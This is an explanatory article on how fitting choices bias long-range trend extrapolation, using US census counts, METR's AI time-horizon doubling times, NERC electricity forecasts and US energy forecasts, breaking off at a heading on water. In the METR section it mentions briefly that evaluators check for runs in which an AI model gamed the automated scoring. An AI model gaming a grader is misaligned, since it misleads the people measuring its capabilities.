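# Extrapolating fitted growth trends: how fitting choices bias long-range forecasts of technology and resource use

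## What a fitted trend shows and what a forecast adds

Trend extrapolation forecasts a quantity from its own past. An analyst finds the line or curve that comes closest to a series of measurements and extends it beyond the last data point. People have done this with population, energy use, oil output, prices, computing power and the size of economies, often for decades ahead. Extrapolation is also a standard tool for forecasting technology. In *Quantitative Technology Forecasting*, Tsai, Berleant and colleagues (2023) review 25 studies that used it and note that success depends on picking a suitable curve.

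Choosing the curve is only one of the analyst's decisions, and most of them aren't visible in a finished chart. Two curves can nearly match over the past and be far apart fifty years later. The window is the stretch of past data the analyst uses, and the horizon is the time from the last data point to the date of interest. The functional form is the type of curve, such as a straight line or growth by a constant percentage, and the fit is the curve of that type that comes closest to the data by some stated measure.

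### Seven census counts and a curve

According to the census, taken every ten years, the population of the United States rose from 5.3 million in 1800 to 31.4 million in 1860, growing between 32% and 37% each decade. *Implications of Prospective United States Population Growth in the 1960s* includes a chart of the long series, in which the growth rate is virtually stable over the same sixty years.

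| Year | Census count (millions) | Fitted curve (millions) | Count compared with curve |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1800 | 5.31 | 5.34 | −0.5% |
| 1810 | 7.24 | 7.16 | +1.1% |
| 1820 | 9.64 | 9.61 | +0.3% |
| 1830 | 12.87 | 12.90 | −0.2% |
| 1840 | 17.07 | 17.31 | −1.4% |
| 1850 | 23.19 | 23.23 | −0.1% |
| 1860 | 31.44 | 31.17 | +0.9% |

Growth by a constant percentage per period is exponential. Its formula is P(t) = L × (1 + g)^t, where t is the number of years since 1800, L is the level (the height of the curve in 1800) and g is the growth rate. L and g are the parameters, which the analyst estimates from the data.

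The easiest way to estimate the level L and growth rate g is to take logarithms. On a logarithmic scale, equal distances stand for equal multiplications, so the step from 5 to 10 million is as tall as the step from 50 to 100 million. An exponential curve becomes a straight line on that scale, because log P(t) = log L + t × log(1 + g). The line is usually fitted by least squares, which minimizes the sum of squared vertical distances to the points. For the seven census counts, this gives a level of 5.34 million and a growth rate of 2.99% a year.

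The growth rate can also be expressed as a doubling time, the time the quantity takes to double at that rate. It equals log 2 divided by log(1 + g), or 23.6 years in this case. A doubling time only restates the growth rate and is not a forecast. The biologist Wyman (2003) agrees with a colleague that a doubling time calculated from one current growth rate is wrong when growth rates are changing, as they are for most populations.

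A residual is the gap between a data point and the curve. The largest in the table is 1.4%, in 1840. R-squared summarizes the residuals in one number, which is 1 minus the sum of the squared residuals divided by the sum of the squared distances of the points from their average. A value of 1 means the curve runs through every point, and a value of 0 means it does no better than a flat line at the average. For the logarithms of the census counts, the two sums are 0.00043 and 2.42, so R-squared is 0.9998, which few fits to social data exceed.

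### Running the curve forward

Small differences in a growth rate compound. A quantity that grows 2% a year for 50 years ends up 2.7 times as large as it began, and at 3% it ends up 4.4 times as large.

| Horizon | Multiplied by, at 2% a year | Multiplied by, at 3% a year | Ratio of the two |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 years | 1.22 | 1.34 | 1.10 |
| 25 years | 1.64 | 2.09 | 1.28 |
| 50 years | 2.69 | 4.38 | 1.63 |
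| 100 years | 7.24 | 19.22 | 2.65 |

After ten years, the two rates give results 10% apart, a gap that a noisy series could easily hide. After a century, the faster one has produced more than two and a half times as much. An error in the level doesn't compound, so a curve that starts 5% too high stays 5% too high. A given proportional error in the growth rate matters more when growth is faster. A technology that doubles every 2 years improves 1,024-fold in 20 years, but if the true doubling time is 1.8 years, the improvement is about 2,200-fold.

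Extended to 1910, fifty years past the end of the window, the census curve gives 136 million people, while the census that year counted 92 million. For 1960 the curve gives 591 million, against a count of 179 million. The population still grew between 1860 and 1910, but by an average of about 2.2% a year instead of 3.0%, and that difference compounded over fifty years.

Abraham Lincoln extrapolated US population growth in his annual message to Congress of December 1862. He applied the average growth rate per decade since 1790 and projected about 252 million people for 1930, but the census that year counted 123 million. He used such projections to argue that a larger nation would find it easier to pay for compensated emancipation.

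### Three assumptions that R-squared cannot support

Up to 1860, the curve is a description. It summarizes seven numbers with two parameters, to within 1.4%, and later events don't make that description wrong. Using the curve to forecast 1910 also requires assuming that the same process continues to produce the numbers, that the curve keeps its form, and that its parameters keep their values.

The parameters are the easiest of these to check afterwards. In the American case, the growth rate g fell by about 0.8 percentage points. The assumption of a constant growth rate also failed, because the chart in *Implications of Prospective United States Population Growth in the 1960s* shows the rate falling persistently from 1860 to 1930, slumping in the 1930s and then rising again.

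A change in the process behind a trend can be harder to spot. The demographer Keyfitz (1982), in *Can Knowledge Improve Forecasts?*, describes how fertility in many of today's rich countries fell without interruption from about 1870 to 1935, and forecasters found it safe to assume that each year's decline would repeat the last. They explained the decline by saying that parents wanted their children to rise in the world and, because schooling was expensive, had fewer of them. Then in the 1940s Western populations began to grow rapidly, and the upswing lasted two decades before the decline resumed in the 1960s. Keyfitz reports the historian Philippe Ariès's argument that the earlier fall came from parents' ambitions for their children, and the later one from adults' wish for careers and lives of their own. If Ariès was right, the two declines had different causes, even though they look like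 a single interrupted trend.

An R-squared of 0.9998 is not evidence for any of the three assumptions, partly because it depends only on the data in the window. If two countries had the same census counts up to 1860, and afterwards one kept growing at 3% while the other slowed down, the trend fitted to those counts and its R-squared would be the same for both.

The other reason is that R-squared is high for any series with a strong trend. It compares the residuals with the total spread of the data, and when a quantity has grown sixfold, nearly all the spread is growth. Any rising curve will capture most of it. A straight line fitted to the unlogged counts, which adds 420,000 Americans every year, has an R-squared of 0.94. Yet it is plainly the wrong curve, since it puts the population of 1800 at 2.6 million, half the true count. For 1910 it gives 49 million, well below the true figure of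 92 million, while the other fit is too high.

Sixty years of steady growth are some evidence about later growth, because whatever kept the rate close to 3% would probably not disappear suddenly. For 1870, ten years past the fitted data, the curve gives 41.8 million. The count was 38.6 million, so the forecast was 8% too high over a decade that included a civil war. But the reason to trust the curve for a decade is a judgement about births, migration and land, and the close fit adds little to that judgement. Chatfield (1998) points out in *Prediction Intervals* that models are often less accurate on new data than their fit to past data would suggest.

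### Projection and forecast

The figure of 136 million can be read as a projection or a forecast. A projection is what follows if a stated curve or assumption continues to hold, whether or not anyone expects it to. If the US population grows by 2.99% a year from 1860, it will reach 136 million in 1910. That is arithmetic, so the actual count of 92 million does not refute it. A forecast is a claim about what will happen, and it should come with a probability or a range. As a forecast of the number of Americans in 1910, 136 million was too high by nearly half.

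In 1960, *Science* published *Doomsday*, in which von Foerster, Mora and Amiot fitted a curve to two thousand years of human population. On that curve, the number of people becomes infinite on Friday, 13 November 2026. The subtitle says this will happen "if it grows as it has grown" over that period. The journal printed several letters in response, and Umpleby's bibliography in *Papers on World Population* lists a reply by the three scientists, dated 13 April 1962 and titled "'Projections' versus 'Forecasts' in Human Population Studies". With the subtitle's condition, the result is a projection, and a critic who shows that growth must slow has disputed the condition but not the calculation. The main title, however, gives an exact date without the condition, so it reads as a forecast.

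Readers paid attention to the date rather than the conditions attached to it. TIME's headline, *Doomsday in 2026 A.D*, stated the year without qualification, while the article below it listed the conditions, including no large-scale disaster, a cooperative world society and an unlimited food supply. The following year, in the New Zealand newspaper article *Future Of The Human Race*, the physicist Keay wrote that according to a "forecast" there would be standing room only before very long.

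Demographers drew no fine distinction between projections and forecasts until the mid-1940s, according to Keyfitz (1984) in *The Social and Political Context of Population Forecasting*. P. K. Whelpton, the pioneer of modern population forecasting, called the future numbers "estimates". Then the birth rate rose unexpectedly and embarrassed the official agencies. Demand for figures was too strong for the agencies to stop publishing them, but they needed to keep the failures from discrediting their solid work, the censuses and surveys. Calling the future numbers projections, meaning only the results of stated assumptions, protected the agencies from blame.

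It did not change how people used the numbers. Keyfitz's account of the users' reasoning is hard to fault. They assume that an agency would not publish figures nobody could use, and that it must have picked its assumptions because it found them reasonable. He adds that people are apt to read even statistics with no future date, such as growth rates and doubling times, in the same way.

There is still a case for the label "projection". Governments want to know what present rates imply, if only to decide whether to change them. The *Population projections* page of the French research institute IPP fairly describes such a calculation: "if such trends continue, then such a population will result". Demographers writing in the Council on Contemporary Families' *Don't Panic* (2025) say that projections can be accurate if we know the future rates of birth, death and migration. That is reasonable,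 but knowing those rates is most of the difficulty. Keyfitz objected to the label in 1982 because agencies often stated their assumptions vaguely or not at all, so nobody could redo the calculation. They also published high and low variants without giving the probability that the truth would fall between them. He therefore treated official projections as forecasts and judged them as such.

The UK's Office for Statistics Regulation notes in *Forecasts and projections* that the education ministry uses its projections of pupil numbers to work out demand for school places. A ministry that plans classrooms around a projection is relying on it to come true, whatever it is called. The writer Gilman, in *The Future Has No Data*, calls population projections of more than a generation "ideological documents" that borrow the standing of weather forecasts. Projections that long do depend mostly on assumptions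 about future fertility, but readers can replace an assumption that is openly stated, which makes the projections more useful than Gilman allows.

### Four sources of error

A long-range forecast from a fitted curve can go wrong in four ways. Single observations scatter randomly, which is called noise. The parameters are misestimated, because a finite and noisy window never reveals the exact growth rate. The analyst may have chosen the wrong functional form. And the series may undergo a structural break, a lasting change in its level, growth rate or mechanism. The forecasting researcher Rob Hyndman gives essentially this list in *Prediction intervals too narrow* (R-bloggers, 2014). Other lists differ a little. *The Implications of Uncertainty for Monetary Policy* (Reserve Bank of Australia, 1999) adds a mismeasured starting point and points out that shocks accumulate as the horizon lengthens.

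Forecasters usually report their uncertainty with a standard error, which measures how much an estimate would vary if the same process produced new data with new noise. It doesn't account for changes in the process itself. A confidence interval, the range built from a parameter's standard error, usually covers only error in the parameter estimates, as Free Range Statistics' *Why time series forecasts prediction intervals aren't as good as we'd hope* (2016) explains, and assumes that the model is right and will stay right. A prediction interval, the range within which a future value should fall with a stated probability, is meant to cover every source of error, but in practice the standard formula for a fitted line includes only parameter error and noise.

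| Source of error | Example | In the standard error of the growth rate? | In the usual prediction interval for a fitted line? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Noise | The 1840 count lies 1.4% below the curve | Only through its effect on the estimate | Yes |
| Misestimated parameters | Growth of 2.95% a year that the fit puts at 2.99% | Yes | Yes |
| Wrong functional form | A constant percentage for a rate that tapers off | No | No |
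| Structural break | The upturn in births in the 1940s | No | No |

The census curve shows how much the missing rows can matter. The standard error of its growth rate is 0.018 percentage points, which gives a 95% range of 2.94% to 3.03% a year. The usual prediction interval for 1910 is 130 to 142 million, far above the actual count of 92 million. The interval is narrow because the seven points lie almost exactly on a line and the formula assumes that the line is the right model.

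Short-range forecasts don't usually miss by that much, but their ranges also tend to be too narrow. Hyndman and colleagues tested one common family of forecasting models on data they had held back, and the models' 95% intervals contained the outcome only 71% to 87% of the time.

Most of the work in a long-range forecast therefore goes into the two rows that the formulas don't cover. The analyst first chooses the series, data points and start date, then looks for breaks inside the window, and then picks a curve, knowing that several may fit about equally well. Next, the analyst estimates the range of error, checks the trend against its causes and any physical or economic limits, and finally tests the whole method on past data, using only what a forecaster could have known at the time.

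## Choosing the series, the data points and the start date

Before fitting a curve to most series, an analyst has to decide what to count, which observations to include and how far back to go. Each decision can change a long-range forecast as much as the choice of curve does. With the seven census counts, the analyst only had to choose where to begin and end, because the census tries to count everybody once a decade.

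### Yearly amounts, running totals and records

Analysts can record oil output, chip sales or patents as a flow (the amount each year) or as a running total. The running total nearly always looks smoother on a chart. Suppose a mine produces 10, 14, 7, 12, 9, 13, 6, 11, 8 and 10 tonnes over ten years. Those figures have almost no trend, and a straight line fitted to them has an R-squared of 0.07. The running total is 10, 24, 31, 43, 52, 65, 71, 82, 90 and 100 tonnes, and a straight line fitted to it has an R-squared of 0.997.

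Using running totals does not make the mine's output any more predictable. Each total includes all the earlier output, so neighbouring points share most of their content and cannot differ much. The usual standard error treats every point as independent evidence, which running totals are not, so it is much too small. Totals also make a sudden drop in output harder to see. If the mine closes in year eleven, the flow drops to zero, but the total stays at 100, about 10% below the fitted line. Even when the total is what matters, as with cumulative carbon emissions, it is safer to forecast the flow and add it up.

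The choice between a total and a figure per person also affects the forecast. An economy that grows 3% a year while its population grows 1% is growing about 2% per person. If the total keeps growing at 3%, it will be 4.4 times as large in fifty years. But if the population stops growing and output per person keeps growing at 2%, the total will be only 2.7 times as large. Anyone who extrapolates the total is therefore also forecasting the population, usually without thinking about it.

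Forecasters of technology must often choose between tracking the average product and tracking the best one so far. A series of records can never fall, because it leaves out any product that doesn't set a new record. Records also tend to rise when more products are released, even if the typical product is no better. The best of ten random draws from a bell curve lies about 1.5 standard deviations above the average, on average, and the best of a hundred about 2.5. A record series is still the right choice for forecasting what the best system will do in 2030, but it can't show how fast the ordinary system is improving.

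### How METR estimates a time horizon

METR, a non-profit that tests AI models, publishes a widely followed series on the length of software task that leading models can handle. *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* defines a model's 50% time horizon as the task duration at which METR predicts the model will succeed half the time. Duration here means the time a human expert needs for the task, not the time the AI spends on it. AI agents are usually several times faster than people on the tasks they complete.

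To get one point on the chart, METR first needs a human time for each task. It pays professionals in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity to attempt the tasks, and takes the geometric mean of the successful times, which one very slow attempt distorts less than it would an ordinary average. Then it runs the AI model on each task six times. A program scores the results, and staff check for runs in which the model gamed the scoring. Finally, METR fits a curve for each model that relates its chance of success to the human time. Nguyen and Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, write it as

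log(p / (1 − p)) = α − β × log₂(t)

where p is the chance of success and t is the human time. The parameter α reflects the model's general ability, and β is the penalty each time the task doubles in length. At p = 0.5 the left side is zero, so the 50% time horizon is 2 to the power α/β. The 80% time horizon comes from the same curve. With β at 0.6, for instance, a model whose 50% time horizon is two hours has an 80% time horizon of about 24 minutes.

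The fitted curve has only two parameters, so results on long tasks also affect its estimates for short ones. In a note on the measure's limitations, METR (2026) points out that the 80% time horizon isn't an independent estimate, and that a model can lower it by doing better on hard tasks. More successes on long tasks flatten the curve, which lowers the estimated chance of success on short tasks.

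The 50 per cent success rate used to define a time horizon is an average across tasks, not the chance of success on each one. METR put GPT-5's time horizon at about 2 hours 17 minutes. On tasks that take people between 90 minutes and 3 hours, GPT-5 always succeeded on about a third, always failed on another third, and had mixed results on the rest.

The trend comes from a second fit, which puts a straight line through the logarithms of the time horizons plotted against the models' release dates. The first stage doesn't use the release dates, so the procedure doesn't build exponential growth into the points.

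### Doubling times from different windows

METR's Kwa and colleagues introduced the measure in March 2025. They found a doubling time of 212 days, or about 7 months, over the whole window from 2019, and 118 days from 2024 on. The forum post *METR Time Horizons* notes that the early evidence for a speed-up rested on only six data points, and that METR's enlarged task suite of January 2026 confirmed the speed-up. The post puts the doubling time at 4 months for 2024 and 2025 together and 3 months for 2025 alone.

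Other analysts got different doubling times for nearly the same period. In August 2025, ryan_greenblatt (2025), in *My AGI timeline updates from GPT-5 (and 2025 so far)*, gave about 135 days for the year so far and 185 days for 2024. Cotra (2026), in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*, described growth from 2019 through 2025 as a little less than two doublings a year, but gave a doubling time of about 3.5 months for 2025 alone.

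| Window | Doubling time | Growth in one year | Growth in five years |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2019 to March 2025 (Kwa and colleagues) | 212 days | 3.3-fold | 390-fold |
| January to August 2025 (ryan_greenblatt) | 135 days | 6.5-fold | 12,000-fold |
| From 2024 (Kwa and colleagues) | 118 days | 8.5-fold | 46,000-fold |
| 2025 only (Cotra) | 3.5 months | 11-fold | 145,000-fold |
| 2025 only (*METR Time Horizons*) | 3 months | 16-fold | 1,000,000-fold |

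The five-year column is a projection, and no one cited in the table endorses it as a forecast. It shows how much small errors matter when growth is this fast. If the true doubling time is 3.6 months rather than 3.5, a difference of three days, the five-year multiple falls from 145,000 to 104,000. Switching from the oldest start date to the newest changes the multiple by a factor of several hundred or more.

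A short window gives a poor estimate of the slope, even if the latest data are the most relevant. The standard error of a slope is the scatter of the points around the line, divided by the square root of the summed squared distances of the dates from their average. If six models are released at even intervals over one year, and their time horizons scatter around the line by 0.6 doublings (a factor of 1.5), the squared distances add up to 0.70 and the standard error is 0.6/√0.70, or 0.72 doublings a year. A fitted slope of three doublings a year then has a 95% range of roughly one to five, which corresponds to doubling times from 12 months down to 2.4 months. Halving a window halves both the number of points and the time they span, which makes the standard error about 2.8 times as large.

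Errors in the newest points also distort the trend more in short windows than in long ones. In a March research note, METR (2026) reported that its results were growing more sensitive to the choice of analysis as models solved more of the tasks. Fixing one modelling mistake lowered the 50% time horizons of recent models by up to 20% and had a smaller effect on earlier ones. A 20% cut is about a third of a doubling. If it applies only to the last point of a one-year window, a doubling time of 3.5 months, measured from the first point to the last, becomes 3.9 months. In a six-year window, the same cut raises a 7-month doubling time to only 7.2 months.

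### Cotra's forecast for 2026

On 14 January 2026 Ajeya Cotra, who now works at METR, forecast the longest 50% time horizon that METR would report by the end of the year. The longest so far was about five hours, for Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5. The rule of thumb of two doublings a year gave 20 hours. Because the recent trend might be faster, she raised her median to 24 hours. Her 20th percentile was around 15 hours and her 80th around 40.

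On 20 February METR estimated the time horizon of the next model, Claude Opus 4.6, at about 14.5 hours, which it corrected to about 12 in March. The seven-month trend would not have reached 12 hours until the summer. On 5 March, seven weeks after her forecast, Cotra wrote that it already felt much too conservative. She now guessed that the time horizon would be more than 100 hours at the end of the year, if anyone could still measure it.

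In her footnotes, Cotra calculates what each window would have implied. Starting from five hours at the beginning of January, she gets 16 hours from the 212-day doubling time, 43 hours from the 118-day one and 54 hours from the 2025 trend. She had used neither of the faster rates in January, and she now thinks she would have done better to extrapolate from only the previous year. She also found a smaller mistake in her start date, since the five-hour model had come out on 24 November. Counting from then raises the three figures to about 19, 53 and 68 hours.

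Cotra had used the faster trend only to add four hours to the slow one, though it was a rival estimate more than twice as high. The February result alone could not settle which window was right, because its 95% range ran from 5.3 to 66 hours. Opus 4.5 had scored about 5 hours 20 minutes on the same suite, so the bottom of the range would mean no growth in two and a half months, and the top would mean a doubling every three weeks. A simple count of solved tasks was more persuasive. The suite had 19 tasks that would take people more than eight hours, and Opus 4.6 solved 14 of them at least once in six tries.

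### Whether the scale is even

Any doubling time counts going from 3 minutes to 30 as equal to going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, since both are tenfold increases. Nguyen and Fithian, statisticians at Berkeley, tested that assumption on 228 of METR's tasks and 26 AI models. In METR's formula, difficulty rises in a straight line with the logarithm of the time a task takes a human. They let the line bend, with the same bend for every AI model, and the new version predicted successes better on held-out data. Their line is nearly flat between 2 and 30 minutes and rises in a nearly straight line elsewhere. This suggests that half-hour tasks are hardly more difficult for an AI model than two-minute ones, and that going from 3 minutes to 30 was much easier than the next tenfold increase.

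GPT-4's time horizon of about 4 minutes falls within the flat stretch, so a window that starts with GPT-4 begins with some easy doublings. But the flat stretch can't explain the speed-up in 2025. Running the 3.5-month doubling time back from the five hours of November 2025 puts the leading models at about 35 minutes at the start of that year, which is where the flat stretch ends, so the fastest growth in the series came on the harder part of the scale. Nguyen and Fithian don't dispute the exponential growth.

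*General capability* (Lewis, 2026) raises a more basic objection, that AI capability has no interval scale. On an interval scale, one more unit always means the same amount of improvement, as one more degree Celsius always means the same increase in temperature. Lewis argues that without such a scale, one can't call AI progress exponential or a new model a big leap. The objection matters little for a forecast of the time horizon itself, because hours are a good unit, but it does matter when someone reads a tenfold time horizon as a tenfold capability.

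### Errors in the human times

The human completion times in the chart are less reliable than they appear. METR had no valid measurements for 29% of the tasks in the enlarged suite and used an expert's estimate for those. Measurements are scarcest for the longest tasks. According to Cotra, people had been timed completing only 5 of the 19 tasks longer than eight hours, and the other 14 times were estimates.

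ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, carried this uncertainty through the whole calculation. The doubling time changed by less than 10% in every variation, but the time horizons were much less stable. A systematic error in the human times as large as the typical difference between two people would raise or lower the time horizons by a factor of 2.3. METR also leaves out failed human attempts, which makes tasks look shorter than they are. Counting those attempts raises the time horizons by 28% to 47%.

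On a logarithmic scale, multiplying every point by the same number moves the fitted line up or down without changing its slope, which is why such large errors barely change the doubling time. They still change the date at which a model reaches a given level. A 2.3-fold error equals 1.2 doublings, which shifts that date by about four months at the fast rate and eight months at the slow one.

An error that grows with task length would change the slope of the trend line. ErnestScribbler suggests one possible error of this kind, which the public data can't test. If METR gave its harder tasks to stronger people, the long tasks look shorter than they should. Suppose the effect is nil at 5 minutes and a factor of two at 5 hours. The measured growth between those points is 60-fold, or 5.9 doublings, but the true growth is 120-fold, or 6.9 doublings. The true doubling time would then be about 14%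 shorter than the measured one, so progress would have been faster than the chart shows.

### Test tasks and real work

The writer Ramez Naam criticised the series in November 2026 in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, which compares it with figures that OpenAI and Google have published about AI use inside the two companies. Naam (2026) finds that METR-style estimates at 80% success are 33 times OpenAI's internal time horizon and 41 times Google's. For the best model as of 1 September, his reconstruction gives 26.7 hours, compared with 12 minutes from OpenAI's data and 9 minutes from Google's.

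However, Naam compares the companies' data with time horizons that he and others extrapolated from the Epoch Capabilities Index, a composite of many AI benchmarks, rather than with METR's own measurements. Any error in that conversion affects the ratio. METR's tasks also have clear instructions and an automatic test of success, while work inside a company often has neither. If the gap were a constant factor of 33, it would be an error in the level of the trend, equal to five doublings, or a delay of about a year and a half at one doubling every 3.5 months. Naam also found that from June to October, OpenAI's internal time horizon grew much more slowly than the extrapolations did, which would matter more for a long-range forecast. Four months is a very short window, so this trend is uncertain for the same reason as the 2025 trend, but if the gap kept widening, METR's doubling time wouldn't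 apply to real work.

METR concedes much of this. Its human completion times come from people who, like new hires, know little about the project, and someone who knew the work would be faster. It expects time horizons to differ by several orders of magnitude across kinds of work. AI agents did worse on messier tasks, and their performance dropped substantially when METR judged the work as a whole rather than by an automatic test. In May 2026, METR added that measurements above 16 hours are unreliable with its existing tasks.

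On 20 November, Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) published METR's next round of measurements in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, whose full title adds that the capabilities "are getting harder to measure". Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) reports that the update has much longer tasks and more open-ended ones. Some capabilities kept improving exponentially, but METR's staff judged none of the AI-designed evaluations useful. Before adding the new points to the old chart, forecasters should check that the old and new task suites give the same models similar scores, because a change of tasks can look like a change in the growth rate.

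### Which points to leave out

When METR (2026) enlarged its task suite in January, it re-estimated only 14 of the 33 models it had scored before. Some models were no longer available. GPT-2, GPT-3 and GPT-3.5 would have needed major changes to the software around them. Others had been so far behind the leaders at release that they were unlikely to affect the trend. Leaving these models out makes sense for a series about the best models, and the new estimates mostly fell within the old error ranges. But the 14 models would be a poor sample for estimating how fast the typical model improves, because some weaker models were deliberately left out.

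The series also has gaps at the recent end, where they do the most harm to a trend fitted over a short window. METR has limited capacity and doesn't test every release. In spring 2026 it listed Claude Opus 4.7, Grok 4.3 and GPT-5.5 among the models without a time horizon.

*The economic alignment problem of artificial intelligence* (O'Neill, Vrizzi and colleagues, 2026) fits a doubling time of about 7 months to METR's 80% time horizons for 2019 to 2025 and extends the curve to 2030. On that curve, AI will be about 5,000 times more capable than GPT-4 and 200 times more capable than GPT-5. Lewis objects to reading the scale this way, and the multiples also depend on the period used for the fit. Halving the doubling time squares the multiple, so at 3.5 months the 200 becomes 40,000. The slower rate has some support at 80% reliability. A commenter on *METR Time Horizons* observed that the 80%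 series sped up for a while, then returned to its earlier slope after OpenAI's o3 model. But the faster estimates were already out when O'Neill and colleagues were writing, and they could have added a second line to the chart to show readers how much the result depended on the start date.

*AI and Compute* (OpenAI, 2018) found that the computing power behind the largest AI training runs had doubled every 3.4 months since 2012. Its chart covered well-known systems that had used a lot of computing power for their time. Over the longer window from 2010 to 2024, O'Neill and colleagues report a doubling every 5 to 6 months for the leading models. *METR Time Horizons* cites growth of three- to fourfold a year, which is a doubling every 6 to 8 months. Extending the 2018 trend by five years gives a 205,000-fold increase. A doubling every 5 to 6 months gives a 1,000- to 4,000-fold increase, so the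 2018 rate overshoots by a factor of 50 to 200.

Choosing which series to fit is also a form of selection. The research group Epoch AI found that progress had accelerated on three measures of AI capability, but all three lean towards programming and mathematics, where software can check the answers and AI companies have concentrated their training. It found no acceleration on another measure, but that measure had only about a year of earlier data, so a formal test had little chance of detecting one.

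### Refitting from every start date

No rule identifies the correct start date. To find out how much the choice matters, an analyst can list every start date that a reasonable person might defend, preferably before seeing any forecasts, then refit the curve from each and report all the results.

The American census provides an example with a known outcome. Suppose an analyst in 1911 has the counts from 1800 to 1910 and wants to forecast the population in 1960. An exponential fit ending in 1910 gives the following.

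| First census in the window | Growth rate a year | R-squared | Projection for 1960 (millions) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1800 | 2.67% | 0.995 | 391 |
| 1820 | 2.57% | 0.99 | 361 |
| 1840 | 2.42% | 0.99 | 325 |
| 1860 | 2.21% | 0.997 | 282 |
| 1880 | 2.04% | 0.998 | 255 |

Every fit looks excellent, but the highest projection is one and a half times the lowest. The 1960 count was 179 million, below every projection. The spread across start dates therefore measures how sensitive the projection is to that one choice, and is not a prediction interval. Every row still assumes that growth continues at a constant rate.

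The order of the rows is more informative than the spread. Each later start date gives a lower growth rate, which means that the rate was falling and that the United States had no single growth rate to estimate. Estimates that rose and fell as the start date moved would have suggested noise instead. An analyst in 1911 could have seen the decline without any later data.

METR's series drifts the other way, with doubling times that get shorter as the window moves towards the present. Applying the same routine in January 2026 to the five-hour time horizon from November 2025 gives a forecast of 19 to 68 hours for the end of 2026. This range reflects what the data could support more accurately than a median of 24 hours does. Which part of the past an analyst should keep depends on whether such a drift is gradual or comes from a break at a particular date.

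## Finding breaks in a trend and forecasting after them

Americans bought 291 billion kilowatt-hours of electricity in 1950 and 1,392 billion in 1970, according to the US Energy Information Administration's *Monthly Energy Review* (2018). An exponential curve fitted to the review's figures for every fifth year from 1950 to 1970 rises 7.9% a year, with an R-squared of 0.99. Extended to 2000, the curve gives 13,700 billion kilowatt-hours, about four times the 3,421 billion Americans actually bought that year.

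Growth in electricity use slowed abruptly after the 1973 oil embargo. The National Academies' *Historical Perspective*, written in the mid-1980s, puts it at 6.7% a year from 1960 to 1973 and 2.0% a year from 1973 to 1983. Higher energy prices, a weaker economy and more efficient equipment all contributed.

### The NERC fan

NERC, which monitors the reliability of the North American power grid, has published utilities' combined demand forecasts every year since 1974. *Analysis Examines Recent Projections of Electric Power Demand*, from the US government energy laboratory NREL, lists them from 1977, when utilities expected demand to grow 5.7% a year over the next decade. They lowered the figure nearly every year, to 4.0% in 1980 and 2.8% in 1983, until it settled at about 2% in the late 1980s. On a chart, the successive forecasts spread out below one another like a fan, and in 1985 the economists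 Charles Nelson and Stephen Peck published a retrospective on "the NERC fan".

Averaging over a long window produces a similar fan by itself, because the years before the break leave the window only one at a time.

| Year | Average growth over the previous 20 years | Utilities' forecast for the next 10 years | Growth in sales over the next 10 years |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1980 | 5.7% | 4.0% | 2.6% |
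| 1985 | 4.6% | 2.2% | 2.6% |
| 1990 | 3.4% | 2.0% | 2.3% |

The utilities forecast more accurately than the twenty-year average did in all three years, though by 1985 they had cut their forecast too far. In 2004, readers of Public Utilities Fortnightly were disputing in its *Letters to the Editor* whether NERC's forecasts consistently ran too low.

It's harder to say whether the utilities should have adjusted sooner. To find out, Nelson, Peck and Uhler (1989), in *The NERC Fan in Retrospect and Lessons for the Future*, compared the forecasts with benchmarks from simple, well-established models. National Economic Research Associates' *NERC summary load forecasts* suggests that the forecasts were optimistic because forecasters did not foresee the economic slowdown, and because they either expected high electricity prices to be temporary or underestimated how much customers would respond to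 them. In 1975 nobody could know how long the high prices would last, so the first few forecasts are easier to excuse than the later ones.

The Washington Public Power Supply System planned five nuclear plants for expected demand that never came and completed only one, according to the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists' *Why data center growth forecasts are essential to mitigating their impact* (2026). Some customers in the Pacific Northwest are still paying for the unfinished plants.

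By the early 1990s NERC was also publishing a range, with an 80% probability that peak demand would grow between 0.7% and 2.9% a year from 1991 to 2001. Hudson (1993), in *Analysis of Recent Projections of Electric Power Demand*, doubted this range because the 4% growth that NERC had projected a decade earlier would have fallen well outside it. Sales grew 2.3% a year from 1990 to 2000, so the range seems to have been about right.

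### Forecasts of American energy use in 2000

Electricity forecasters were not unusually inaccurate. In *What Can History Teach Us?*, Craig, Gadgil and Koomey (2002) reviewed long-range forecasts of total US energy use in 2000. Actual use was 103 exajoules (an exajoule is a billion billion joules).

| Forecast | Year published | Energy use in 2000 (exajoules) | Error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Resources for the Future, medium projection | 1963 | 141 | +37% |
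| Dupree and West, US government | 1972 | 201 | +95% |
| Dupree and a colleague, revised | 1975 | 172 | +67% |
| Hudson and Jorgenson | 1979 | 168 | +63% |

The 1972 forecast assumed growth of 3.6% a year, about the rate of the previous two decades. The 1975 revision accounted for the embargo, higher prices and new government policies, but was still far too high.

The 1963 study's forecast for 1980 was almost right, but only by luck. In the 1960s energy use grew faster than the study assumed, and after 1973 it grew much more slowly, so the two errors nearly cancelled. Anyone who checked the forecast in 1980 would have judged it a success, though its steady growth rate was wrong both before and after the break.

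The economists Hudson and Jorgenson assumed oil and electricity prices for 2000 that were close to the actual ones, so wrong prices can't explain the error in their forecast. Sanstad and others, cited by Craig and colleagues, found that models of this type reproduce actual energy use in 2000 only with prices several times higher than the real ones. The models assumed that the old relation between price and consumption would continue, but it changed, partly because technology did.

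In 1976 the energy analyst Amory Lovins published a "soft path" scenario, meant to prove that a low-energy future was possible, and it matched energy use in 2000 almost exactly. However, it had energy use falling by then, while actual use rose 1.7% a year during the 1990s. The 1963 study similarly got the level right for 1980 but the trend wrong.

Craig and colleagues add that a forecast can fail because people act on it. Some of these forecasts influenced energy policy, which may explain part of their error. That explanation fits a warning of shortage better than it fits the 1972 projection, which extrapolated past growth.

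### Water

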